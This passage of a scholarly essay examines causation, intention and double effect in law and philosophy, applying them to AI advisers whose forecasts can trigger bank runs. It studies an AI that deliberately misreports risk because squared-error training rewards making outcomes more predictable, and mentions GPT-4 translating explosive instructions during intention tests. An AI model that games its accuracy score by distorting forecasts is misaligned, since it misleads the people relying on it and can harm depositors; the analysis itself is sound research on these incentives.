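The clearest use of the rule in English criminal law is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in 2007. *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a case note, gives the facts. A man asked Simon Kennedy for something to make him sleep. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin, gave it to him and told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently. The man injected himself, returned the empty syringe and soon afterwards stopped breathing.

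A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction. The Lords had to decide when someone who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes it and dies, and they answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." They relied on Hart and Honoré and on the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams. Williams had written in 1989 that urging someone to act may make the act much more likely, but does not cause it in the way a stove causes a kettle to boil.

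Kennedy couldn't be guilty as an accomplice either, because injecting yourself wasn't a crime. Likewise, a company whose AI encouraged a bank run couldn't be an accomplice, because withdrawing your own savings is legal.

The Court of Appeal's *R v Pagett* (1983) concerned very different events. In June 1980, David Pagett took his former girlfriend Gail Kinchen hostage in a block of flats in Birmingham. She was 16 and six months pregnant. He pushed her ahead of him up a dark staircase and fired a shotgun at two police officers, who instinctively fired back. Three of their bullets hit her, and she died of her wounds.

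Pagett was guilty of manslaughter although the police fired the fatal shots. According to the judgment reproduced in *Pagett, Regina v*, a later act breaks the link only if it was "so independent of the act of the accused" that the law should treat it as the sole cause. The judges held that officers who shoot back to save their lives and do their duty aren't acting independently in this sense.

Hart and Honoré can accommodate this result, since pressure and duty are both on their list of exceptions. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, finds the fit strained. The officers' shooting was voluntary and careless enough to make the police liable in a civil case, so it is odd to call it unfree in the criminal one. It is just as odd, according to the article, to hold up a heroin user who craves his next dose as a model of free choice. (The law does make exceptions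 for vulnerable people, but nobody relied on them in *Kennedy*.)

The article also considers why judges applied the rule in *Kennedy* but not in two earlier cases in which victims reacted to an assault. One possible reason is that the attackers forced their victims to react somehow, whereas Kennedy put no pressure on the man who asked him for heroin. Pagett's hostage-taking likewise forced the officers to react. If this is what matters, a bank run includes both kinds of case. The first depositors to withdraw could have ignored the forecast, but those who joined the queue an hour later had to respond to a danger that the forecast had helped to create, even if only by deciding to wait.

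### Whisky and a hidden purpose

A recent English case considered how much a person must know for her choice to be informed. It is directly relevant to AI advisers because the outcome depended on whether not knowing someone else's purpose is enough to make a choice uninformed.

Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher aged 69, died in 2015 after drinking whisky and taking a sedative. Benjamin Field had pretended to love him, secretly drugged him for months and stood to inherit under his will. The prosecution alleged that Field, intending to kill Farquhar, gave him whisky, the sedative or both, or smothered him. Field denied it, but a jury convicted him of murder in 2019. The judge had told the jurors that giving Farquhar the whisky could be a cause of his death even if he agreed to drink it, unless he knew that Field meant it to kill him.

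An appeal court approved this direction in 2021, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer. A false friend persuades the swimmer to go into the sea by promising to rescue him, but doesn't intend to do it. The swimmer doesn't know how dangerous the swim is, so his choice isn't informed. The judges thought Farquhar was in a similar position because he believed he was drinking with someone who would look after him.

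In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal rejected the comparison and quashed the conviction. The swimmer goes into the water because of the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar drank because he counted on Field's help, and he knew he was drinking whisky. The judges added that the answer would be different if Field had secretly given him the sedative, since the whisky would then have been far more dangerous than Farquhar realized. The jury had never had to decide whether that happened.

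In December 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the conviction couldn't stand, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. It held that *Kennedy* is still good law and that a person's decision to drink isn't uninformed just because the supplier secretly wants them to die. Field will face a retrial.

An AI adviser can likewise hide either the danger of a choice or the purpose behind its advice. If it falsely tells depositors that an insurer will cover their losses, they resemble the weak swimmer because they misjudge the danger of leaving their money in the bank. But suppose the bank's enemies have tuned the AI to favor a run, and its forecast of 0.6 is still accurate. By the reasoning in *Field*, the depositors are as well informed as they would be if the AI had no such purpose. The purpose may still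 matter for reasons other than whether their choice was informed.

Depositors who read 0.6 may also not know that the chance would have been 0.3 if nobody had read a forecast. That ignorance seems harmless to their own decisions, because the others have now read the forecast and the risk each depositor faces is 0.6. Readers who follow an AI's mistaken answer, as Shaw and Nave's participants usually did after consulting the chatbot, are in a worse position. Nobody forces them, but *Kennedy* lists mistake as well as deception among the exceptions, so a choice based on a wrong answer may leave the link between advice and harm intact.

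### Foreseeability as the rival test

In US negligence law, by contrast, a later act generally doesn't break the link if the defendant should have guarded against that kind of act. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out the rules in its Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a defendant who was negligent because somebody might act in a certain way is still liable if somebody does, even if the act is a crime.

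Under section 29 of the *Restatement (Third)*, defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies the same limit when someone else's independent act also contributed to the harm, so the test is no longer how free that person was. Suppose a company lets its AI publish an unfounded forecast that a bank will fail. This is careless mainly because depositors may panic, so the company can't use their panic as an excuse.

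English judges reason similarly in some negligence cases. In *Dorset Yacht Company v Home Office* (1970), young offenders in the government's custody damaged yachts. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable for failing to control them, since their behavior was to be expected.

The answer depends largely on how a court describes the risk. Honoré imagines that someone wrongfully blocks a path, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker slips and falls in, the harm is clearly within the risk. If a stranger pushes him in, the court has to decide whether the risk was "falling into the canal" or "ending up in the canal". In the bank example, a frightened depositor's withdrawal is plainly within the risk of a careless forecast, but the robbery of someone carrying her savings home might or might not be.

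The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a more general version of this view. He held that the more a person's behavior is to be expected, the less likely it is to break the link, whether or not it is voluntary. He also considered how strongly the first person had provoked the second. When a trivial remark sets someone off, that person's own character explains most of the reaction, but an act that only an extreme provocation could have produced is partly attributable to whoever provoked it.

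*Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this to a case from 2018, in which a woman threw acid over her former partner. After months of constant pain, with no prospect of recovery, he asked doctors in Belgium to end his life, which they lawfully did. Both he and the doctors made careful, informed decisions. On Hart and Honoré's formula, both decisions seem to break the link between the attack and his death. On Feinberg's account, the attacker remains responsible because nothing less than such injuries would have led him to choose death. The Court of Appeal said that the jury should consider whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury acquitted her of murder and convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

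Feinberg's question about the strength of the push suits AI advice quite well, because experiments can measure that strength. Velez and colleagues, for example, found that one open conversation pushed people much harder than weeks of hidden arguments did. But Feinberg adds that a light push does not excuse someone who knowingly exploits another person's weakness.

### Is the break really about causes?

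Williams defended the rule about free choices as a principle for assigning responsibility. He didn't think it was a scientific theory, and he accepted that people can study human behavior as the effect of causes. Critics have asked why courts should then present the rule as a finding about causation.

The legal scholars Jane Stapleton and Richard Wright hold that only the first step concerns causation. They see the second as a decision about who should pay, and think judges should give their reasons for it openly. Stapleton, as quoted by Summers, calls judicial appeals to common sense "an empty slogan". The philosopher Michael Moore objects on different grounds. He thinks causation comes in degrees and can fade over a long series of steps, but that a free choice has no special power to cut it off. On his view, the AI's announcement could have contributed more to the run than any single depositor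 did, since each withdrew only her own savings and the announcement reached all of them.

Defenders of Hart and Honoré can answer that a causal explanation always picks out some conditions from many. A physicist and a political scientist will name different causes for the collapse of the same building, and both can be right. So a distinction that is useless in physics may still be a real causal distinction in history or law.

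Psychologists can test whether ordinary people think as Hart and Honoré supposed. Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people use words. Summers draws instead on experiments and concludes that abnormality and choice are both well founded as criteria for how people select causes.

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested the role of abnormality in a 2008 experiment. Participants read about a receptionist's desk that ran out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each took one. Only the assistants were allowed to take them. Participants tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant hadn't. In another 2008 study, David Lagnado and Shelley Channon gave people stories in which a chain of events led to harm. People rated intentional acts as more of a cause than unintentional acts or physical events, and they rated later events higher than earlier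 ones. Both results favor Hart and Honoré. But people also gave higher ratings to acts whose results were easy to foresee, which fits the rival rule.

These experiments support the view that people tend to pick out later, deliberate acts as causes. They don't show that such an act reduces an earlier person's contribution to nothing, which is the result in *Kennedy*. They also couldn't show whether courts should follow ordinary judgment when the two rules lead to different verdicts.

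### When the adviser can predict the choice

Both rules developed around advisers who could only guess what people would do. The following is an argument from those rules about an AI that could reliably predict its readers' choices, not a statement of existing law.

Suppose a depositor asks an AI about her bank. The AI could accurately tell her either that there is a 60% chance of a run or that the bank's assets exceed its debts. It predicts that she will withdraw her money after the first answer and leave it there after the second, and such predictions are right 95% of the time. It gives the first answer, and she withdraws her money.

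Under Hart and Honoré's rule, her choice can still be free. The AI told her nothing false and didn't pressure her, and she could have ignored it. If she is otherwise a competent adult, her decision breaks the link between the advice and the harm. But the same would be true of ten thousand other depositors. By choosing which true answer to give each of them, the AI could in practice determine whether the bank fails, yet under this rule it would have caused none of the withdrawals.

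The best defense of the rule is that predicting a choice doesn't control it. If your friends know you well enough to be sure you will refuse a bribe, refusing is still your own choice. If being predictable made people less free, those with the steadiest characters would be the least responsible for what they do. A defender can also point to the exceptions for deception and pressure, and to the separate liability for giving people reasons to act, which can apply even if the depositor chose freely.

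I find this convincing about the depositor and much less so about the AI.

A person who chooses to withdraw after hearing an AI's advice is responsible for withdrawing, but this clears the AI's maker only if just one party can be responsible for an act. Williams thought so, and held that the last person to choose freely replaces everyone before her as the responsible party. Feinberg saw no difficulty in saying that one person caused another's voluntary act. A friend who foresees your decision also differs from one who picks what to tell you because of the decision it will produce.

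The foreseeability rule has the opposite problem. Suppose one person in 5,000 will take ordinary advice about fasting to a dangerous extreme. One AI adviser can't identify that person, while a better one can do so from the conversation. Both give this person the same answer, and the same harm follows. The first adviser could predict only a remote chance of that harm, but the second could predict it with near certainty. The better an AI forecasts its users' reactions, the more harm its maker could be held responsible for, including harm from users' foolish or criminal decisions. Companies would then have a reason to build advisers with less information about their users, or to avoid recording the advisers' predictions.

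Supporters of the rule can reasonably reply that foreseeing a harm doesn't make someone negligent. A weather service is right to issue a storm warning even though it knows some drivers will crash while fleeing. Publishing the 0.6 forecast might also be reasonable if depositors would otherwise lose their savings without notice. The second fasting adviser differs because it could have given this one person a safer answer. The *Restatement (Third)* already treats a defendant's superior knowledge as relevant to whether the defendant took reasonable care, and few people object when courts expect more of a specialist than of a passer-by.

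This reply keeps the rule but leaves most of the question to a different test. If an AI foresaw every reaction, no harm would be unforeseeable, so foreseeability would no longer limit anything. Staying silent wouldn't help, because the AI would foresee the results of silence too. A court would need a standard of care for AI advisers to decide which answers were unreasonable to give.

A court would also have to decide whose foresight counts. The AI made the prediction, but only people and organizations such as companies can be legally responsible, and perhaps nobody at the company knew this reader existed. The court could treat the prediction as something the company knew, something the company should have checked, or something nobody knew. Under the foreseeability rule, the company's liability could depend on that choice.

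## Does it matter whether the effect was intended or only foreseen?

An adviser's hidden purpose may change how we judge the adviser, even if it doesn't make anyone's choice uninformed. The operator who bet against the bank's shares wanted a run, while the honest adviser who announced the same forecast of 0.6 only foresaw that announcing it would make a run more likely.

Philosophers disagree about whether intending an effect, rather than only foreseeing it, changes what someone is morally allowed to do. Criminal lawyers make a similar distinction but draw the line in a different place, and computer scientists have recently tried to define intention precisely enough to test a machine for it.

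### Two bombers

According to the doctrine of *double effect*, it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker if she intends to save her own life, not to kill, and uses no more force than she needs.

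The usual modern version has four conditions:

1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect isn't the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the harm.

The philosopher Michael Walzer added in 1977 that people must also try to reduce the harm, even at some risk or cost to themselves.

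The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect compares two wartime pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing the bombs will also kill nearby civilians. Even if both are certain to kill the same number of people, the doctrine forbids the terror raid and permits the tactical one if the target is important enough.

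Lack of intent alone never excuses a harm. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she aims only to relieve the pain. Less absolute versions of the doctrine of double effect hold that causing harm as a means is sometimes permissible but needs a stronger justification than causing it as a side effect.

An adviser that announces 0.6 so that depositors can protect their savings could meet all four conditions. Publishing a forecast is neutral in itself, and depositors learn about the danger from the forecast, not from the run. The adviser would still have to show that the warning justifies adding 30 percentage points to the risk. The operator has no such defense, because the bet pays off only if the bank is harmed.

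### Can any harm become a side effect?

Critics object that a clever description can turn almost any means into a side effect. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined explorers who have dynamite and are trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the entrance. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp's *Quinn on Double Effect* quotes the explorers' protest that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought believers in double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say where to draw the line.

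The *closeness problem* is the difficulty of deciding which effects are too close to someone's aim to count as side effects. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a man agrees to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo, shoots the zookeeper, and says he intended only to kill a mammal. Stuchlik (2021) sets out to defend the doctrine of double effect in *The Closeness Problem*, but acknowledges that we can describe intentions so finely that a person hardly ever needs to intend a harm. The doctrine therefore needs a rule for what counts as too close, and it is very hard to find one that isn't arbitrary.

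Some defenders accept these narrow descriptions of what a person intends. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) reports that followers of Aquinas think a person can fire a flame-thrower at an attacker intending only to incapacitate him. In 1989, Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether someone deliberately involves the victims in something that serves her purpose and thereby harms them, even if she doesn't intend the harm itself. The terror bomber has a use for the civilians, whereas the tactical bomber would be just as successful if they weren't there. Similarly, the operator can't claim to have wanted only a lower share price, because the plan works by making depositors panic.

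A problem with Quinn's solution is that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends also deliberately involves a victim, himself, although defenders of double effect usually cite his death as a permissible side effect. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the objection remains unsolved.

Joshua Knobe found in the 2000s that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they morally disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. We tend to call the death a side effect if the diversion saves five others, but we may be inclined to say the person intended it if the diversion saves a rare wildflower. If people call a bank run intended because they already think it was wrong to issue the forecast,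 the intention can't be their reason for thinking it was wrong.

### The act and the person

Judith Jarvis Thomson made a different objection in 1991. If a pilot asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital, she argued, the answer should depend on facts about the factory, the hospital and the war. It would be strange to tell him that it depends on what he would intend as he released the bombs. T. M. Scanlon developed this view in 2008, arguing that a bad intention is evidence of a person's character and of what he will do, but usually doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. On this view, if the honest adviser may announce 0.6, so may the operator, although we should think worse of the operator.

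Defenders of double effect can answer that an intention guides what a person does. If the civilians move to another town, the terror bomber will follow them, while the tactical bomber will still attack the factory. Permitting someone to act on an intention therefore means permitting whatever changes he would make to carry it out. This reply is weak for a bomb already falling, but stronger for an AI that answers questions every day. If depositors stopped panicking at a forecast of 0.6, an AI tuned to cause bank runs would look for a number that still frightened them.

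Some laws do make an act's legality depend on the intention behind it. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the example of spoofing, in which a trader places orders she intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. An honest trader who changes her mind may place and cancel the same orders. Spoofing is deceptive only because of the trader's intention, so the intention matters even if, as Scanlon's supporters could say, the deception is what makes spoofing wrong.

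### Virtual certainty

In criminal law, a person has a *direct intention* to cause a result if the result is their aim or a means to their aim. The result doesn't have to be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill. The person also doesn't have to want the result for its own sake. In a 1960 English case that Ashton describes, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

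A person has *oblique intention* when they don't aim at a result but are virtually certain it will follow. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin hadn't wanted to harm his son seriously. The judge told the jurors they could find that Woollin had intended serious injury if he realized there was a "substantial risk" of it, and they convicted him of murder.

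The House of Lords replaced this with a conviction for manslaughter. When someone didn't aim to cause death or serious injury, jurors may find that he intended that result only if it was virtually certain to follow from his actions and he knew this. Lord Steyn summarized the rule as "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". He accepted that a terrorist whose bomb kills a bomb disposal officer might therefore escape a murder conviction, since that death wasn't virtually certain. But he noted that manslaughter can also carry a life sentence.

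Later judges read the rule more cautiously. According to a case summary from the LCCSA, an association of London defense lawyers, *Woollin* didn't equate foresight of virtual certainty with intention. Jurors may infer intention from such foresight but don't have to. In the United States, the Model Penal Code, which many states have adapted, distinguishes the two as "purpose" and "knowledge".

The law of oblique intention and the doctrine of double effect can therefore give opposite answers. Under the doctrine, a tactical bomber who is certain that civilians will die doesn't intend their deaths, but jurors applying *Woollin* could find that he does. The breadth of the legal test also causes problems in ordinary emergencies. If a father throws his child from a burning building, knowing that the fall will seriously injure her but that the fire would kill her, jurors could find that he intends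 the injury. Ashton cites a proposal to exclude cases like this, where the person's purpose is to prevent the kind of harm he causes.

For a single bank, no announcement meets the *Woollin* standard, because even announcing 1.0 raises the chance of a run only to 0.8. But suppose an AI announces 0.6 for each of ten such banks, whose fates are independent. If announcements never prevent runs, each announcement has a 0.3 chance of causing one, so the chance that the AI causes at least one run is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. With a hundred banks, at least one such run is virtually certain.

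*Woollin* concerned one victim, so it doesn't settle whether being sure that some bank will suffer is enough for oblique intention. If it is, an honest forecaster with enough readers would obliquely intend some bank runs, and a weather service would obliquely intend some of the crashes that follow its storm warnings. Oblique intention would then distinguish poorly between the honest adviser and the operator.

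### Intention without a mind

Ashton based his definitions of intent for algorithms on the law. An algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause it, and aims at it. The aim can be explicit or implicit. It is implicit if the algorithm estimated that another available action was less likely to cause the result.

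He also defines oblique intention, which includes side effects that are almost certain if the algorithm's plan succeeds. This covers someone who plants an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, because the passengers will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes, even though it might not.

Ashton's definition is much too broad for forecasts, although inferring an implicit aim seems reasonable when somebody fires a gun at another person's head. An AI that announces 0.6 could have announced 0.3 instead, which would have made the chance of a run 0.45. By Ashton's definition, the AI therefore directly intends the run. Any adviser who knowingly increases a risk by mentioning it would likewise directly intend the outcome.

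Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, instead considered what an agent would do if the result were guaranteed. Their agent has beliefs about how its actions affect the world and assigns a value, or utility, to each outcome. It intends to affect something if, once we fix that thing as its action would have left it, an alternative action becomes at least as good. A bystander who diverts a trolley away from five people and onto one would still divert it if that one person were sure to survive, so he doesn't intend the death.

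The closeness problem comes back when the side track loops around to the main one, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The bystander intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but he intends the death if one variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of model. An AI rewarded for long queues outside a bank might likewise intend the queues but not the bank's failure, unless its model had one variable for both.

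Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on the set of alternatives we consider (the reference set). Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if the alternative is a job that pays the same and wouldn't impress her, he intends only to impress her.

### An exact definition

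*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) kept the idea of guaranteeing a result but fixed a flaw in how the earlier work identified intended outcomes. Its example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gets its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running. By the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user to keep "watching" only when he is asleep, because that is the best possible outcome, even though the algorithm can't make him fall asleep.

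Ward and colleagues therefore define intention for particular *settings*. A setting specifies everything that is left to chance, such as whether the user is tired. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing what to do, and U is its total utility. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings. The setting e belongs to the set for every variable in O. W stands for all these sets of settings together.
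2. For at least one alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, E(U; π) ≤ E(U; π̂, with Y as under π in W).
3. Condition 2 fails if we remove anything from Y or from any of the sets of settings.

The left side of condition 2 is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the chosen settings, the variables in Y took the values they would have taken under its own policy. If the alternative is then at least as good, the agent's reason for preferring its own policy was to produce those outcomes.

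For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to be paid anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

Y can be larger than O because people may have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough alone. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax. Condition 3 excludes side effects, such as receiving the charity's newsletter. The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs, so if a man planning to murder his uncle accidentally runs over someone he thinks is a stranger, he doesn't intend to kill his uncle, even if the victim turns out to be his uncle.

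This definition covers direct intention, including results the agent seeks as a means to something else. It doesn't cover oblique intention, where the agent foresees a result as virtually certain but doesn't seek it. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend a result only if its decision affects the result and the result affects its utility.

### Testing the bank's adviser

Suppose the settings are 100 equally likely moods among the depositors, numbered from most nervous to calmest. In moods 1 to 30, a run happens whatever the AI announces. Announcing 0.6 also causes runs in moods 31 to 60, and announcing 1.0 causes them in moods 31 to 80.

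One AI, the exaggerator, tries to minimize the expected squared difference between its announcement and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. The next section explains why this can reward exaggeration.

| The AI announces | Chance of a run | Expected error | Expected error if the chance is held at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
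| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The exaggerator announces 1.0 because its error is then 0.20, lower than the 0.24 it would get from the honest 0.6. If runs happened in moods 1 to 80 whatever it announced, it could reduce its error to 0.16 by announcing 0.8. This satisfies condition 2, so raising the chance of a run was part of its reason for announcing 1.0.

Which runs the exaggerator intended depends on the reference set. If the only alternative is 0.6, then 1.0 and 0.6 tie at 0.20 when the chance is held at 0.8. The exaggerator then intends the runs in moods 61 to 80, which 0.6 wouldn't have caused. If the only alternative is 0.3, it intends no runs, because 0.3 would be a worse forecast than 1.0 if the chance were 0.8. If an AI can announce any probability, its announcement should be compared with all of them. Otherwise its maker could clear it of intending the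 runs by choosing a convenient alternative.

A second AI, the matcher, tries only to announce a number equal to the resulting chance of a run. It announces 0.6. If the chance stayed at 0.6 whatever it announced, 0.6 would still be the only correct announcement. The result is the same if we fix the outcome in only some of the moods, since 0.6 remains the only self-consistent forecast. The matcher therefore doesn't intend the run, although it knows that its announcement doubles the risk.

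Both AIs would switch to announcing 0.3 if depositors stopped reacting, so an AI can be sensitive to its effects without intending them. The difference between sensitivity and intention shows only when we guarantee the result instead of removing the effect. The exaggerator then lowers its announcement from 1.0 to 0.8, while the matcher keeps announcing 0.6.

The test can also miss steering. In Perdomo's example, announcing any probability of a run on a bank makes that probability correct. Suppose the exaggerator announces 1.0 for one of these banks, which makes a run certain and gives an error of zero. Announcing 0.5 would have given an error of 0.25. If the run were guaranteed whatever the AI announced, 1.0 would still be the best announcement, so by the definition the AI didn't intend the run. Yet it may have preferred 1.0 to 0.5 only because a certain run is easier to predict. The test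 misses this because the announcement determines the AI's score as well as influencing depositors, so the AI still has a reason to announce 1.0 when the run is guaranteed.

### Can we test a trained network?

These calculations assume that we know what each AI is trying to achieve. For a trained neural network, we usually know only how its developers trained it and how it behaves. Ward and colleagues therefore proposed a second, behavioral version of their test, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. Ward and colleagues proved that both versions give the same answer if the system always chooses the best policy once the outcome is guaranteed and switches only when it gains by doing so.

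They first applied this test to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player has to reach a coin. One AI had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and kept running right, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behavior. Another AI, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by the test it had intended to get the coin.

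Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped once the user mentioned a banana but continued if the user mentioned an apple. In another conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. But the ambulance also changed the user's medical situation, which might explain the new advice.

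The test goes badly wrong in a third example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence plausibly made GPT-4 recognize what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. Taken literally, though, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives, which is less plausible. In a conversation, researchers can guarantee an outcome only by telling the model about it, and that information may change the model's behavior for other reasons.

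These individual demonstrations don't show how often GPT-4 behaved in these ways. Later in 2024, MacDermott, Everitt and colleagues proposed measuring how goal-directed a system is by how well we can predict its behavior if we assume it pursues a particular goal. This could help researchers decide whether it makes sense to look for intentions in a system, but it doesn't measure whether the system's internal model distinguishes a bank run from a queue of depositors.

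Intent is hard to determine in humans too. Ashton quotes an English judge who told jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. He thinks it is easier to determine in algorithms because we can inspect them. But he notes that some algorithms learn which actions bring rewards without explicitly predicting what those actions will do.

Researchers could test an AI adviser in a simulation by training it with depositors who react to its announcements, then replacing them with depositors who cause a run 80% of the time whatever it announces. If the AI understood the change and lowered its announcement from 1.0 to 0.8, that would be evidence that it had intended to make a run more likely. But it might keep announcing 1.0 because it had simply learned to do so for fragile banks. By the behavioral test, it would then have had no intention to cause runs, even if announcing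 1.0 had earned good scores in training only because the announcement frightened depositors.

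## Does training an AI for accuracy give it a reason to change the outcome?

The exaggerator in the last section announced that a run was certain, although its announcement raised the chance only to 0.8. It did so without any instruction to cause runs, because it was minimizing its squared error, a standard measure of accuracy that developers also use to train language models as forecasters.

### Why squared error normally rewards honesty

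A *proper scoring rule* grades probability forecasts so that a forecaster can't do better, on average, than by reporting what it believes. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse on average. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared error that the exaggerator minimized, so a lower score is better.

If the event has a fixed chance f and the forecaster reports p, the expected loss is

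f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f − 2fp + p²

= (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The forecaster can't change f(1 − f), so it minimizes the loss by reporting p = f, which makes the other term zero.

The proof works only if f stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. He assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event.

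### The best-scoring forecast of a bank run

In the bank example, the chance of a run depends on the announcement: f = 0.3 + 0.5p. Putting this into the expected loss gives

f − 2fp + p² = 0.3 + 0.5p − 0.6p − p² + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The loss falls steadily as the announcement rises, so the best-scoring forecast is 1.0. The two parts of the loss show why.

| The AI announces | Chance of a run | Error, (p − f)² | Uncertainty, f(1 − f) | Expected loss |
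|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If the AI announces a probability of 1.0 instead of 0.6, the actual chance of a run rises from 60% to 80%. This adds 0.04 of error but removes 0.08 of uncertainty, because an event with an 80% chance is easier to predict than one with a 60% chance. The AI therefore improves its score by misreporting the risk and making a run more likely.

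The score rewards the AI for making the outcome more certain, whether that outcome is a run or no run. Of the two kinds of bank in the first section, the sound ones had a 0.2 chance of a run without a forecast. If the AI announces a chance p for them, its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1p, so it does best by announcing no risk. That keeps the chance at 0.2, whereas the self-consistent forecast would have doubled it to 0.4. For the weak banks, which start at 0.4, the expected loss is 0.4 − 0.3p, so the AI does best by announcing 1.0, which raises the chance to 0.9. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an extreme version of this worry, that dead people are more predictable than living ones.

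### How far can the best-scoring forecast stray?

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, fails for some reactions, even when readers dampen the forecast's influence and only one self-consistent forecast exists. They also showed that if the reaction is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth range of possibilities, the probability that a self-consistent forecast between 0 and 1 scores best is zero.

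For example, if the AI announces 0.61 instead of 0.60, the chance of a run rises from 0.60 to 0.605. The squared error is only 0.000025, but the uncertainty falls by about 0.001, forty times as much. Squaring makes a small error much smaller, while uncertainty changes in direct proportion to the misreport. The exception is a self-consistent forecast of exactly 0.5, where uncertainty is at its peak and a small change hardly affects it.

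Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the chance that results from announcing it. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the gap is at most the strength of the readers' reaction multiplied by the forecast's distance from 0.5. For the original bank, this limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.2. If depositors reacted half as strongly, so that announcing p made the chance 0.3 + 0.25p, the best-scoring forecast would be 0.35 and the resulting chance 0.3875, a gap of 0.0375, which equals the limit. A forecaster with weak influence therefore has only a small reason to misreport.

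They then simulated events with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear reactions. Their program found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of these within the time allowed. On average, that forecast was a straight-line distance of 0.100 from the resulting probabilities, which is about the error from putting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. In a quarter of cases, the distance was more than 0.138. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.152 away from the self-consistent one.

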